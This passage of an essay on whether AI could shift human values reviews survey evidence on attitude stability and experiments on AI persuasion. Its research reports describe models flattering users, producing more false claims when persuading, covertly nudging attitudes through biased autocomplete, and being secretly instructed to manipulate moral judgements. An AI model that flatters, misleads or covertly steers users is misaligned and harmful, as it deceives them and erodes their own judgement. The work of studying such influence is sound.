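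None of these designs fully separates the three effects. A person's age is the current year minus her year of birth, so any two of age, period and cohort fix the third, as the sociologist Stephen Vaisey explained to an audience at Johns Hopkins, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2023). Suppose that an attitude depends on all three:

score = A × age + P × year + C × birth year

Adding any number k to A and C, and subtracting it from P, leaves every predicted score unchanged, because k × (age − year + birth year) is always zero. The data therefore cannot show whether each generation is born more tolerant and stays that way, or whether the times make everyone more tolerant while ageing makes them less so. These two explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if the times changed. Researchers can choose between them only by making an assumption from outside the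 data, such as that ageing has no effect on the attitude.

In the best-known theory of value change, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people form their basic values when young, and that those who grow up in prosperity and safety care less about obedience to the group and more about self-expression and personal freedom. If so, the values of a country that gets rich should change slowly and predictably for decades, as secure generations replace insecure ones. This can be the main way values change only if adults keep the values they grew up with.

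### How much adults change

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested whether they do. They used the General Social Survey (GSS), which interviewed panels of American adults three times each, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They compared two models of how a person answers a question she has answered before:

active updating: answer = previous answer + new influences

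settled dispositions: answer = fixed baseline + temporary influences

In the first model, whatever changes a woman's mind also shifts the starting point for her next answer, while in the second the influence wears off. One way to tell the models apart is to look at people who changed their answer between the first and second interviews. About half of them should repeat their new answer at the third interview if the change was temporary or a recording error, and nearly all of them should if they really changed their minds.

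One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews, and 147 of those gave the new answer again. Chance alone would give about 129, so Kiley and Vaisey found evidence of lasting change in about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample. The figure was below 1% for most of their 183 questions and above 5% for none. For about 40% of the questions, they found no sign of lasting change.

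These percentages understate how much people change their minds. If everyone who really changed their mind kept their new answer, and the others kept theirs half the time, the abortion figures would imply 37 real changes, not 18. The figures also cover only two years. If 18 to 37 people changed their minds every two years, and they were different people each time, between a tenth and a fifth of adults would change their minds about abortion in 25 years. But many of those changes would cancel out, so the average might hardly move.

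Vaisey and Kiley (2021) got a stronger result in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, where they compared the models using all three answers. They analysed each question separately in each panel, which gave 536 cases. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of them and active updating in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Only three questions favoured updating in every panel: whether people read a newspaper, go to bars, and keep a gun at home. A gun stays in the home until someone removes it, so its appearance on the list suggests that the method works.

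Other researchers have found more change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* used 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries. It found strong support for the view that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life, although the changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, think the disagreement arises because researchers have asked whether people change rather than how much. Across 609 questions from seven surveys, they found that change within a person is common but generally small. It was less common among American college graduates than among other Americans.

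So most adults keep most of their attitudes, at least over a few years and in ordinary conditions. This is good evidence that adults' values don't shift easily with what they read or hear. It is weaker evidence about a society-wide upheaval, because Kiley and Vaisey's first method cannot detect one. If everyone moved one step in the same direction, the method would absorb the shift into the average and show no updating. Vaisey and Kiley also warn that settled attitudes could change if circumstances did. In their data, lasting change seems mostly to follow major public events.

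Gay rights are the main exception in the 2020 study. Answers to all six questions on the subject showed lasting change, during years when Americans were constantly arguing about same-sex marriage. Age mattered on some other questions. Adults under 30 were still changing their minds about whether most people can be trusted, for example, but older people showed no sign of doing so. An influence that reaches people in their teens and twenties may therefore have a more lasting effect than the same influence at 50.

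### Attitudes that moved quickly, and then stopped

The psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji have tracked attitudes to social groups since 2007 through tests that volunteers take on the Project Implicit website. The volunteers rate their preference from −3 to +3, where 0 means no preference and +3 means, for example, strongly preferring straight people to gay people. They also sort words and pictures by pressing keys as quickly as they can. Someone who sorts faster when "gay" shares a key with "bad" than with "good" has what psychologists call an implicit bias, an association she may not be aware of or endorse.

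The fourth paper in the series, *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, covered 7.1 million tests taken up to 2020. Stated racial preferences had moved 98% of the way to neutrality in 14 years, but stated preferences for the young over the old had moved only 22%. Implicit bias against gay people had fallen by 65%, while implicit biases about age, disability and weight had barely changed. In an article for SPSP, an association of social psychologists, the researchers estimated that at past rates the implicit association of men with careers and women with family would take at least 134 years to disappear.

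The trends up to 2016 predicted the next four years well, but they did not continue after that. In *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026) added 2.5 million respondents from 2021 to 2024 and found that every bias had stalled or grown. The increases were greatest among the young, who had previously led the decline. Younger respondents went from a slight stated preference for gay people (−0.17) to almost none (−0.01), while the older group hardly moved, from 0.24 to 0.27. Conservatives' preference for straight people rose from 0.82 to 1.11, and liberals moved slightly in the opposite direction.

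Some of the changes that the paper calls reversals are tiny. Stated racial bias rose by 79%, but that was a move from −0.04 to −0.01 on a six-point-long scale, and the percentage is large only because the starting point was so near zero. For 11 of the 12 attitudes, the paper's table shows most months inside the range that the old forecasts gave an 80% chance, although the text suggests that most of the new trends fell outside it. The safest reading is that a long decline in bias ended and that attitudes to gay and transgender people became more divided by politics. AI chatbots are unlikely to have started these changes, since most of the implicit trends turned in mid-2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

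Charlesworth and her colleagues weighted their data so that changes in who visits the website would not be mistaken for changes in attitudes. The volunteers are still mostly young, liberal and female, and they chose to take a test about prejudice. A preference between groups is also not quite the same as a value. Even so, the series is a reason to be cautious about forecasts, because fourteen years of steady movement were not enough to predict the next four, or even the direction of change among young people.

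### Countries moving apart

Inglehart's theory also predicts that countries should become more alike as they become rich. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested this using World Values Survey answers from about 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They put the answers to the 40 questions included in every wave on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how widely the countries' averages were spread. The averages had moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions.

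Countries moved furthest apart on tolerance and personal freedom. The spread in their views on whether homosexuality can be justified more than doubled. This is mainly because rich Western countries moved a long way and most others moved little, but some countries moved in opposite directions. Between the first and latest surveys to ask, the share of Australians who said obedience is an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%, while the share of Pakistanis who said so rose from 32% to 49%.

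Economic growth accompanied the new values in Europe, but Jackson and Medvedev found no significant link between the two in Asia or Africa. This favours critics of Inglehart such as the sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt, who thought that each society would modernise in its own way, and the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who expected countries to regroup along old religious lines. Jackson and Medvedev did find neighbouring countries becoming more alike. A defender of Inglehart could reply that cohort replacement is slow and that countries such as Qatar have not been rich long enough for their values to change. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test for several more decades.

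The spread grew more slowly in the later waves. This could be because something is pulling values back, or because values follow random walks, which also spread apart more and more slowly. Seven waves over 40 years are too few to distinguish the two explanations.

Canada and Hong Kong had similar incomes per person in about 2000, and both roughly doubled them by 2020. Over those years, the average answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. On this one question, Canada's change over twenty years (0.25) was larger than the initial gap between Canada and Hong Kong (0.20). Hong Kong's average in 2020 was still below Canada's in 2000.

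The gap between generations seems to be smaller than the gap between some societies. In the Project Implicit data for 2021, younger and older Americans differed by 0.41 points in their stated preference between straight and gay people, or about 7% of the length of the scale. The gap between Canada and Hong Kong was 30% of the scale by 2020. This comparison is rough because the questions were different and the Americans were volunteers. Among those Americans, liberals and conservatives differed by 20% of the scale, much more than younger and older people did.

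These figures also show that cohort replacement cannot explain what happened in Canada. Suppose a third of a country's adults are replaced over twenty years as old people die and children grow up. If nobody else changed, the newcomers would have to score 0.75 higher than the people they replaced to raise the average by 0.25. Immigration also brings in new people, but even if half of the adults were new, the difference would have to be 0.5. The differences between generations are much smaller than that, so many Canadians must have changed their minds as adults. This agrees with what Kiley and Vaisey found about gay rights in the United States.

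How values change matters for AI because cohort replacement can happen only so fast. On the same assumption, only about 8% of adults are new after five years, however much research, invention and argument AI systems produce in that time. Even if the newcomers disagreed completely with the people they replaced, the average could move by only 0.08. For values that change in this way, the speedup *a* in the race between change and understanding stays close to one, whatever AI does to the rest of society. AI could make such values drift quickly only by changing the values of people who are already adults. The panels suggest that this is hard in ordinary times, but Canada's experience suggests that it is quite possible when a whole society is arguing about something. The arrival of very capable AI might well start that kind of argument.

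### From distance to loss

To make some of the measured changes comparable, the table gives each as a percentage of the largest change the scale allows. It also shows how much people would change over a 25-year generation at the same pace. The figures for Canada and Hong Kong come from Jackson and Medvedev, and those for American volunteers from Charlesworth and colleagues.

| Attitude | Where and when | Measured change | Same pace for 25 years |
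|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility is an important quality in a child | Hong Kong, 2000–2021 | 33% | 39% |
| Homosexuality is justifiable | Canada, about 2000–2020 | 25% | 31% |
| Homosexuality is justifiable | Hong Kong, about 2000–2020 | 15% | 19% |
| Stated preference for straight over gay people | US volunteers, 2007–2024 | 9% | 12% |
| Responsibility is an important quality in a child | Canada, 2000–2021 | 6% | 7% |
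| Stated preference for white over Black people | US volunteers, 2007–2024 | 5% | 7% |
| Stated preference for young over old people | US volunteers, 2007–2024 | 3% | 4% |

The top rows show some of the fastest changes on record in these surveys, which is why the researchers chose them. A typical attitude changes much less. Over the four years of each GSS panel, the results for most questions were consistent with no change in the average answer.

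These percentages don't measure how much value was lost, so the 39% isn't comparable to Christiano's 50%. Canada's move of 0.25 is a gain to most of the people who made it and a loss to a Canadian who still thinks homosexuality is wrong, but the figure is the same in either case. The gap between Canada and Hong Kong also doesn't mean that either place has lost 30% of its values. Some of the movement may also reflect new beliefs about facts rather than new values.

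The choice of questions is another obstacle. Survey researchers mostly ask about matters on which people disagree, because a question that everyone answers the same way provides little information. Nobody tracks the share of parents who want their children to be happy, for example. If such values hold steady, surveys exaggerate how much of what people care about is changing. But researchers also drop questions once a dispute is settled. More than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972, and three decades later so few did that the GSS stopped asking. The most complete changes may therefore disappear from the record, and the questions still asked today are more likely to concern unresolved disputes.

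### What people believe about changing values

People's impressions are a poor substitute for these measurements. Psychologists have found consistent errors in how people judge change in themselves, in society and in the opinions of future generations.

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, in *The end of history illusion* (2013), asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, or how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people reported a good deal of change over the past decade and predicted much less for the next.

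Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, pointed out that the psychologists had relied on people's memories of their former selves. A proper test would record people's predictions and then wait to see how much they changed. The panel studies make this weakness more serious. If adults are as settled as Kiley and Vaisey think, at least about politics and morals, people who expect little change may be right, and may instead be overestimating how much they changed in the past. In a radio report from WFDD, the psychologists themselves said that change slows with age, but less than people expect.

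The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had a different objection, which Berreby reported. People can reasonably expect to change in some way without expecting any particular change. If a man's taste in each of five areas, such as food, music and holidays, has an independent 30% chance of changing, he is right to predict that each taste will probably stay the same. Yet the chance that at least one will change is 83%. According to Ellenberg, only the paper's personality study compared like with like. The illusion may be real, but its size is uncertain.

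To the extent that people believe their values will no longer change, they will be careless about value drift. Someone who believes this has no reason to ask how ten years of daily conversation with an AI might change her values. She may also be careless about value lock-in, because permanently fixing today's values seems harmless if she expects to keep them anyway.

*The Belief in a Favorable Future* (Rogers, Moore and Norton, 2017) documents a second belief: people expect future opinion to move towards their own. Supporters of President Trump thought that people in the future would be more likely to support him than oppose him, and his opponents expected the reverse, so at least one group must be wrong. The tendency appeared in several cultures and was stronger than people's well-known habit of overestimating how many others already agree with them. It also affected behaviour in a betting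 experiment and in a field experiment on political donations with 660,542 people.

Rogers said in Harvard Kennedy School's *Paralysis through optimism* that the belief may make people less likely to work for the future they expect. Applied to drift, it would lead people to assume that any worrying change will correct itself. The belief is strongest among people who regard their views as objectively true. Those who are most certain that cruelty is objectively wrong may therefore be the least inclined to guard against a future in which people disagree, although a moral view doesn't spread just because it is true. Someone who holds both beliefs expects to stay as she is and expects everyone else to come to agree with her.

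When people compare the present with the past, they make the opposite mistake and overestimate moral decline. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) found that people in at least 60 countries think morality is declining, and that people have thought so for at least 70 years. Respondents attribute the decline both to individuals becoming less moral as they age and to each new generation being less moral than the last. But in surveys, people's ratings of the morality of those around them have not worsened over time, as they should have if morality had been declining for 70 years.

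Mastroianni and Gilbert attribute the illusion to two familiar biases: people hear more about bad behaviour than good, and bad memories fade or soften faster than good ones. As a result, people see the present as full of wrongdoing and remember the past as kinder than it was. If they are right, the illusion should weaken, vanish or even reverse when people judge those they know well, or when they compare periods before they were born. The researchers confirmed both predictions.

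This is a reason for some suspicion of alarm about value drift. The illusion would make people feel that others had become more selfish since their youth, because of phones, chatbots or anything else, even if nothing had changed. Impressions of strangers deserve the most suspicion, and measured changes in answers to the same question deserve the least.

But the finding does not rule out drift, because people judge their contemporaries by the standards of their own time. A man in 1950 could call his neighbours decent even though most of them wanted to keep a Black family off the street, and his grandson could say the same of neighbours who would be ashamed of the idea. If values and standards change together, ratings of other people's morality can stay level however much both change.

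## Experiments on whether AI can change what people value

Most adults keep most of their attitudes from one interview to the next, but the American panels that gave the clearest evidence of this ended in 2014, years before ChatGPT was released. Randomised experiments can test part of variant (b) of Step 1, the claim that values have hardened only against familiar influences. If AI is a new kind of influence in this sense, people should resist it less than they resist a skilled human, even when the AI works under the same limits as the human.

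The experiments measure four kinds of outcome, which are easy to confuse. A woman who talks to a chatbot about a plan to bring wolves back to her county may come to believe that wolves kill fewer sheep than she thought, a change in factual belief. She may start to support the plan, a change in policy attitude, or give money to a wolf charity, a change in behaviour. Her values change only if she comes to care more about wild animals for their own sake, which would probably also affect decisions unrelated to wolves.

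### Policy attitudes and the number of claims

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the work that followed. Costello and others reported in 2026 that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories. Other teams found that AI can shift voters' preferences and persuade people to buy things or sign petitions.

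Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes an AI persuasive. In three experiments, later published in Science, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a position on one of 707 political issues before and after talking to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them to agree. On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

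Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart. Personalisation mattered surprisingly little. Giving a model information about the participant, or training it on such information, added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that an AI could find the one argument a particular person cannot resist. But these models had only the person's initial opinion, a short explanation of it and, at most, nine facts such as age and political party, which is far less information than an assistant would have after processing ten years of someone's messages.

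Models told to present a lot of facts and evidence were the most persuasive, 27% more so than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than those given only the basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions.

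The added persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent facts made it less accurate but not more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI and humans, including experts, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. Three of the experiments tested attitudes to ten UK policies. AI moved opinion by about 14 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people recruited online, 7.2 for the winners of a persuasion tournament and 8.3 for competitive debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and prepared for about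 eight hours. When 43 of them returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they moved opinion by 9.7 points. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect higher than the AI average.

The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. AI therefore meets only the first half of the hardening test. On policy attitudes, it looks like a much faster version of a well-informed person arguing a case. This fits variant (a), in which AI speeds up ordinary change, better than variant (b).

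Defences that work against slower persuaders could still fail against faster ones. Participants could hardly tell honest partners from dishonest ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. A careful listener might question a few of 12 claims in 15 minutes, but she has little chance of keeping up with 37. If people are used to checking arguments at the pace of human conversation, a fast enough persuader may have a different kind of effect on them, not just a larger one.

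### Influence without an argument

An AI can also change attitudes without arguing. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) asked people to write about public questions while an assistant suggested ways to continue their sentences that were biased towards one side. In two experiments with 2,582 people, participants' attitudes in a survey after the task had moved towards that side. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests and votes for convicted felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A summary by Particle.news puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. That is about an eighth of the scale, similar to the shift after the more persuasive conversations.

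*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) had already found such an effect in 1,506 people who wrote about whether social media is good for society. In the later experiments, most participants did not notice the influence, and warning them did not reduce it. The same suggestions had less effect when presented as a fixed text than when they appeared while people were writing.

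These results fit variant (b) better than the debating experiments do. People are used to others trying to convince them, and can brace themselves, ask about motives or walk away, but they have little experience of a device that finishes their sentences. They may later mistake an opinion it suggested for their own because they wrote it down. Advertising and leading questions also work without open argument, though, so even this influence resembles familiar kinds. The outcome measured is still a policy attitude, and someone who becomes more favourable to the death penalty after an hour of slanted suggestions may value human life just as she did before.

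### Behaviour

In the last of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to an AI, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. The researchers had instructed the AI to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, so it probably changed people's beliefs about what their money could do. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave. If the AI had made people care more about distant children, some of the increase in donations should have remained.

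Flattery affects how people treat those close to them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined how often 11 AI models approve of what users have done. The version published in Science (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models did so 49% more often than humans. The Decoder describes a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer on Reddit explained that visitors to such parks are expected to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

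Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were two to three times as large in a similar experiment where 804 people read about someone else's conflict and imagined themselves in it. Knowing the other person and the history may partly protect people, and experiments with imagined conflicts may overstate the danger.

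The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain the result. A man who hears nothing about how his sister felt may value her as much as ever but not think of her side. Both groups in these experiments received advice from AI, so some of the difference may come from the less flattering chatbot making people readier to apologise. The experiments also recorded only what people said they intended to do, without checking whether they did it.

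The finding on dependence may matter more for value drift. Participants trusted the flattering chatbot more, rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. People would have little reason to seek out the political persuaders in the other experiments, but they would choose to use a chatbot that flatters them. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings would therefore be training it to flatter them.

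### Values proper

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim about values. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people with an average age of 23 rated the immorality of eight acts on a nine-point scale, including a manager promoting a relative who is bad at her job. Participants discussed four of the acts for five minutes each with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. For the other four, they chatted about something neutral, such as cats and dogs.

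When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though that result comes from only 26 people. Ratings did not change significantly after the neutral chats. Participants liked the two chatbots equally and found them equally convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants did not notice the manipulation, but do not seem to have asked them.

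The results could also have another explanation, because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, whatever happens in between. The chatbot always pushed in the same direction as this tendency, arguing for leniency when the first rating was above five and for strictness when it was below. The neutral chats would not reveal the tendency, because they followed a mixture of high and low ratings, and the rises and falls would cancel out in the average. The tendency should also grow over two weeks as people forget their first answers, as the measured effect did. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this explanation out, but choosing the direction at random for every act would have been more convincing evidence.

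Even if the effect is real, the students' values may not have changed. A student who becomes more lenient towards the manager may have thought of excuses for him and still care as much about fairness. If she cared less about fairness, one might expect her to want less punishment too, but punishment ratings did not change significantly when the chatbot argued for leniency.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values with an established questionnaire based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Respondents read descriptions of people with various priorities and rated how similar they were to each person, from 1 to 6. The researchers compared how much weight respondents gave to personal values, such as achievement, power and freedom, and to social values, such as security, tradition and care for others.

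In each of three rounds, 200 American adults read about a dilemma someone had posted online, wrote that person advice and answered a third of the questionnaire. One dilemma was whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. In the second round only, 150 participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed text based on answers from the same three models. The chatbots were instructed to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value.

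All three chatbots moved people towards personal values, by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the fixed text did. Most of this shift came from higher scores for values such as achievement and power, while people's raw scores for concern for others barely fell. How much participants liked the chatbot did not predict how far they moved. The difference from the control group had disappeared one round later, after another dilemma without AI, partly because the control group had been drifting slowly towards personal values too. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text, so the extra time spent thinking may account for some of the effect.

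Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting ranking of values from the priorities that are active while she makes a particular decision. They think the chatbots changed only the active priorities. Such a change would not count as value drift, but it could matter to someone who asks a chatbot for help on the day she has to decide about a job.

Older kinds of influence can also shift answers to such questionnaires. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that changed people's reported values by small to medium amounts, and one half-hour exercise whose effects researchers could still detect four weeks later. The exercise was meant to make people care more about others, while the chatbots had no such aim, so the comparison does not show that AI's influence is weak. A direct test of variant (b) would have an AI and a human lead the same exercise and compare the results a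 month later.

The evidence on moral advice is also about judgements. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Landes, Francis and Everett as evidence that AI can change people's moral stance. Its title says that people defer to AI moral advice "but not blindly". None of these experiments shows a lasting change in values. Teng and colleagues tested people again after two weeks but did not use a values questionnaire. Rahman and colleagues used one but followed people only until the end of a session that typically lasted half an hour.

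### Whether small effects add up

Where researchers tested people again, most effects had shrunk or disappeared.

| Outcome | Study | Time until retest | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy attitudes | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Policy attitudes | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Donations | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | about 4.5 months | none detected |
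| Moral judgements of single acts | Teng and colleagues | 2 weeks | all |
| Value priorities | Rahman and colleagues | next task | none detected |

People who worry about drift can reply that one conversation is the wrong thing to measure, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week and an effect too small to matter once might matter after a thousand repetitions. Whether small effects add up depends on how they fade. In the 2026 study, AI's effect on policy attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a person had one such conversation a month, always pushing the same way, and 40% of any shift survived each month, the total would level off at about 21 points and almost vanish within half a year if the conversations stopped. If the 1.9 points were instead permanent, twelve monthly conversations would leave a lasting shift of about 23 points.

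The measurements give some support to the second picture. If attitudes lost 60% of the shift every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, so part of the effect seems to fade slowly or not at all. But this comparison relies on two studies with different models and participants, and the margin of error around the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3. Permanent shifts also cannot keep adding up at the same rate, because after five years they would total 114 points on a 100-point scale. A second conversation may shift attitudes much less than the first, since the listener has already heard the best arguments.

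Competition between persuaders would slow the build-up further. Participants in these experiments heard one side and then gave their opinion, whereas voters and consumers hear from several. If each of the twelve conversations were equally likely to push either way, the typical lasting shift would be under 7 points instead of 23. But persuaders cancel out only if they disagree. Although ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini come from competing companies, all three moved people towards personal values. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested all approved of users more readily than humans did, so someone who consults several chatbots for balance may get the same push from each.

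The experiments differ from ordinary life in other ways, some of which could lead them to overstate AI's influence and others to understate it. The researchers paid people to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many would choose to sit through long, fact-filled political arguments. In 2025, though, participants could have stopped after two exchanges without losing any pay, and they stayed for seven on average. The persuaders were strangers, and a chatbot that someone has confided in for years might have more influence, or less if that person has learned where it tends to be wrong. Nearly all participants were adults, while the surveys suggest that people are most open to lasting change when young.

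Small lasting effects on values would be hard to detect in studies of this size. With 50 people in each group, Rahman and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 0.37 points. They would have missed a lasting shift of 0.05 points per conversation, yet if such shifts added up, twenty conversations would move someone a full point on a six-point scale. Detecting a 0.05-point shift after one conversation would take about 55 times as many people. It would be cheaper to follow fewer people for longer, which would give the effect time to build up, if it does.

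A decisive trial would randomly assign volunteers to one of several assistants, to use as they liked for six months or a year. The assistants would differ in how much they flattered or which considerations they raised, and some people would use two that leaned in opposite directions. A control group would have no assistant. Researchers would measure values with Schwartz's full questionnaire before the trial, every month during it and six months after removing the assistants. They would also record choices that involve some sacrifice, such as giving time to a sick relative. Such work is feasible, since Teng and colleagues cite a longitudinal randomised trial of extended chatbot use, though it studied psychosocial effects. If small effects add up, the groups' values should move further apart with every month of use and stay apart afterwards. If the effects fade, the gap should stop growing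 within the first few months and close once people lose the assistant.

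## What the use of deployed AI systems shows

Until someone runs such a trial, the nearest substitute is records of what people ask AI systems and how the systems answer. These records cover millions of conversations that weren't staged for research. But they include no comparison group of people living without AI, and they don't measure anyone's values before and after using it. They can show which influences people meet and how often, but researchers have to infer how those influences affect people's values.

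### The values an assistant expresses

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, examined which values the company's assistant, Claude, brings to its conversations. The study took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to interpret or judge rather than mainly report facts. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations and attached short labels. An "AI value" was any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to shape an answer. For example, if a man complains that his job isn't what he was promised and Claude suggests that he reshape the role, the label might be "personal agency". The models labelled users' values only when users stated them outright.

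The models found 3,307 different AI values. The most common were "helpfulness" and "professionalism", each in about 23% of conversations, and "transparency", in 17%. These are mostly standards for doing a job well. More contestable values appeared in particular settings, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice. If an assistant stressed boundaries more than patience or loyalty, everyone who asked it about a marriage would be nudged in the same direction. The labels show that boundaries came up unusually often in such advice, but not whether the assistant stressed them more than patience or loyalty.

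When users expressed values, Claude supported them in 66% of conversations, acknowledged them neutrally in 15%, reframed them in 10% and resisted them in 8%. It resisted strongly mostly when users wanted harmful or explicit material. These figures are fairly reassuring about whether Claude openly pressures people to change their values. They also mean that users mostly hear their own values endorsed, which does little to help them notice a mistake.

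Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the value labels they checked, but a label like "helpfulness" fits almost any conversation with an assistant. Two of the classifications also seem inconsistent. In one, 55% of conversations contained no stated human values, while in the other, 64% contained values for Claude to respond to, perhaps because implied values were counted. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to see helpfulness in its own answers, and that their method doesn't record whether the user or the AI raised a value first, which is needed to tell who influenced whom.

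### Handing over moral judgements

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that might lead people away from their own values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers distinguished distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions. For example, a woman might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It could press her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the forest she cares about, which would distort her value judgement. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates her view, which would distort her actions if she sent it. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are,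 so the researchers measured only the *potential* for distortion. For value judgements, this means how far a person hands moral questions over to the AI. The rates below come from Anthropic's published summary.

| Potential distortion | What a severe case looks like | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
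| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In the typical value-judgement case, someone asks whether she was wrong in a quarrel or whether her boyfriend is manipulative, and Claude gives a firm verdict. It might call the boyfriend "toxic" and tell her to leave. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. Some of the verdicts concern facts more than values, because a woman who wrongly comes to think her boyfriend is lying may still want the same things from love. Sharma and colleagues concede that a judgement of character can concern either facts or values.

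The classification worked in two stages. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In tests, the small model kept almost 90% of relevant conversations, and over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. Being within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Moderate value-judgement cases were ten times as common as severe ones, so if the larger model rated just 5% of the moderate cases as severe, about half of the cases it rated severe would be mistakes.

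The researchers also searched for signs that harm had happened, such as users regretting a message that Claude had written for them. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, of distorted actions in 0.018%, and of distorted value judgements in none. But their method depends largely on people saying in the same conversation that something went wrong, and someone whose values had changed would have no reason to complain. The method could therefore easily miss value drift, especially where the drift was most complete.

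We also don't know how these rates compare with those in life without AI. People have always asked friends, priests and advice columnists who was in the right, and a loyal friend will often call an ex-boyfriend toxic on little evidence. The experiments on flattery suggest that chatbots approve of people more readily than humans do, but nobody has run the same classifier on conversations between friends.

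### Ratings and the trend over time

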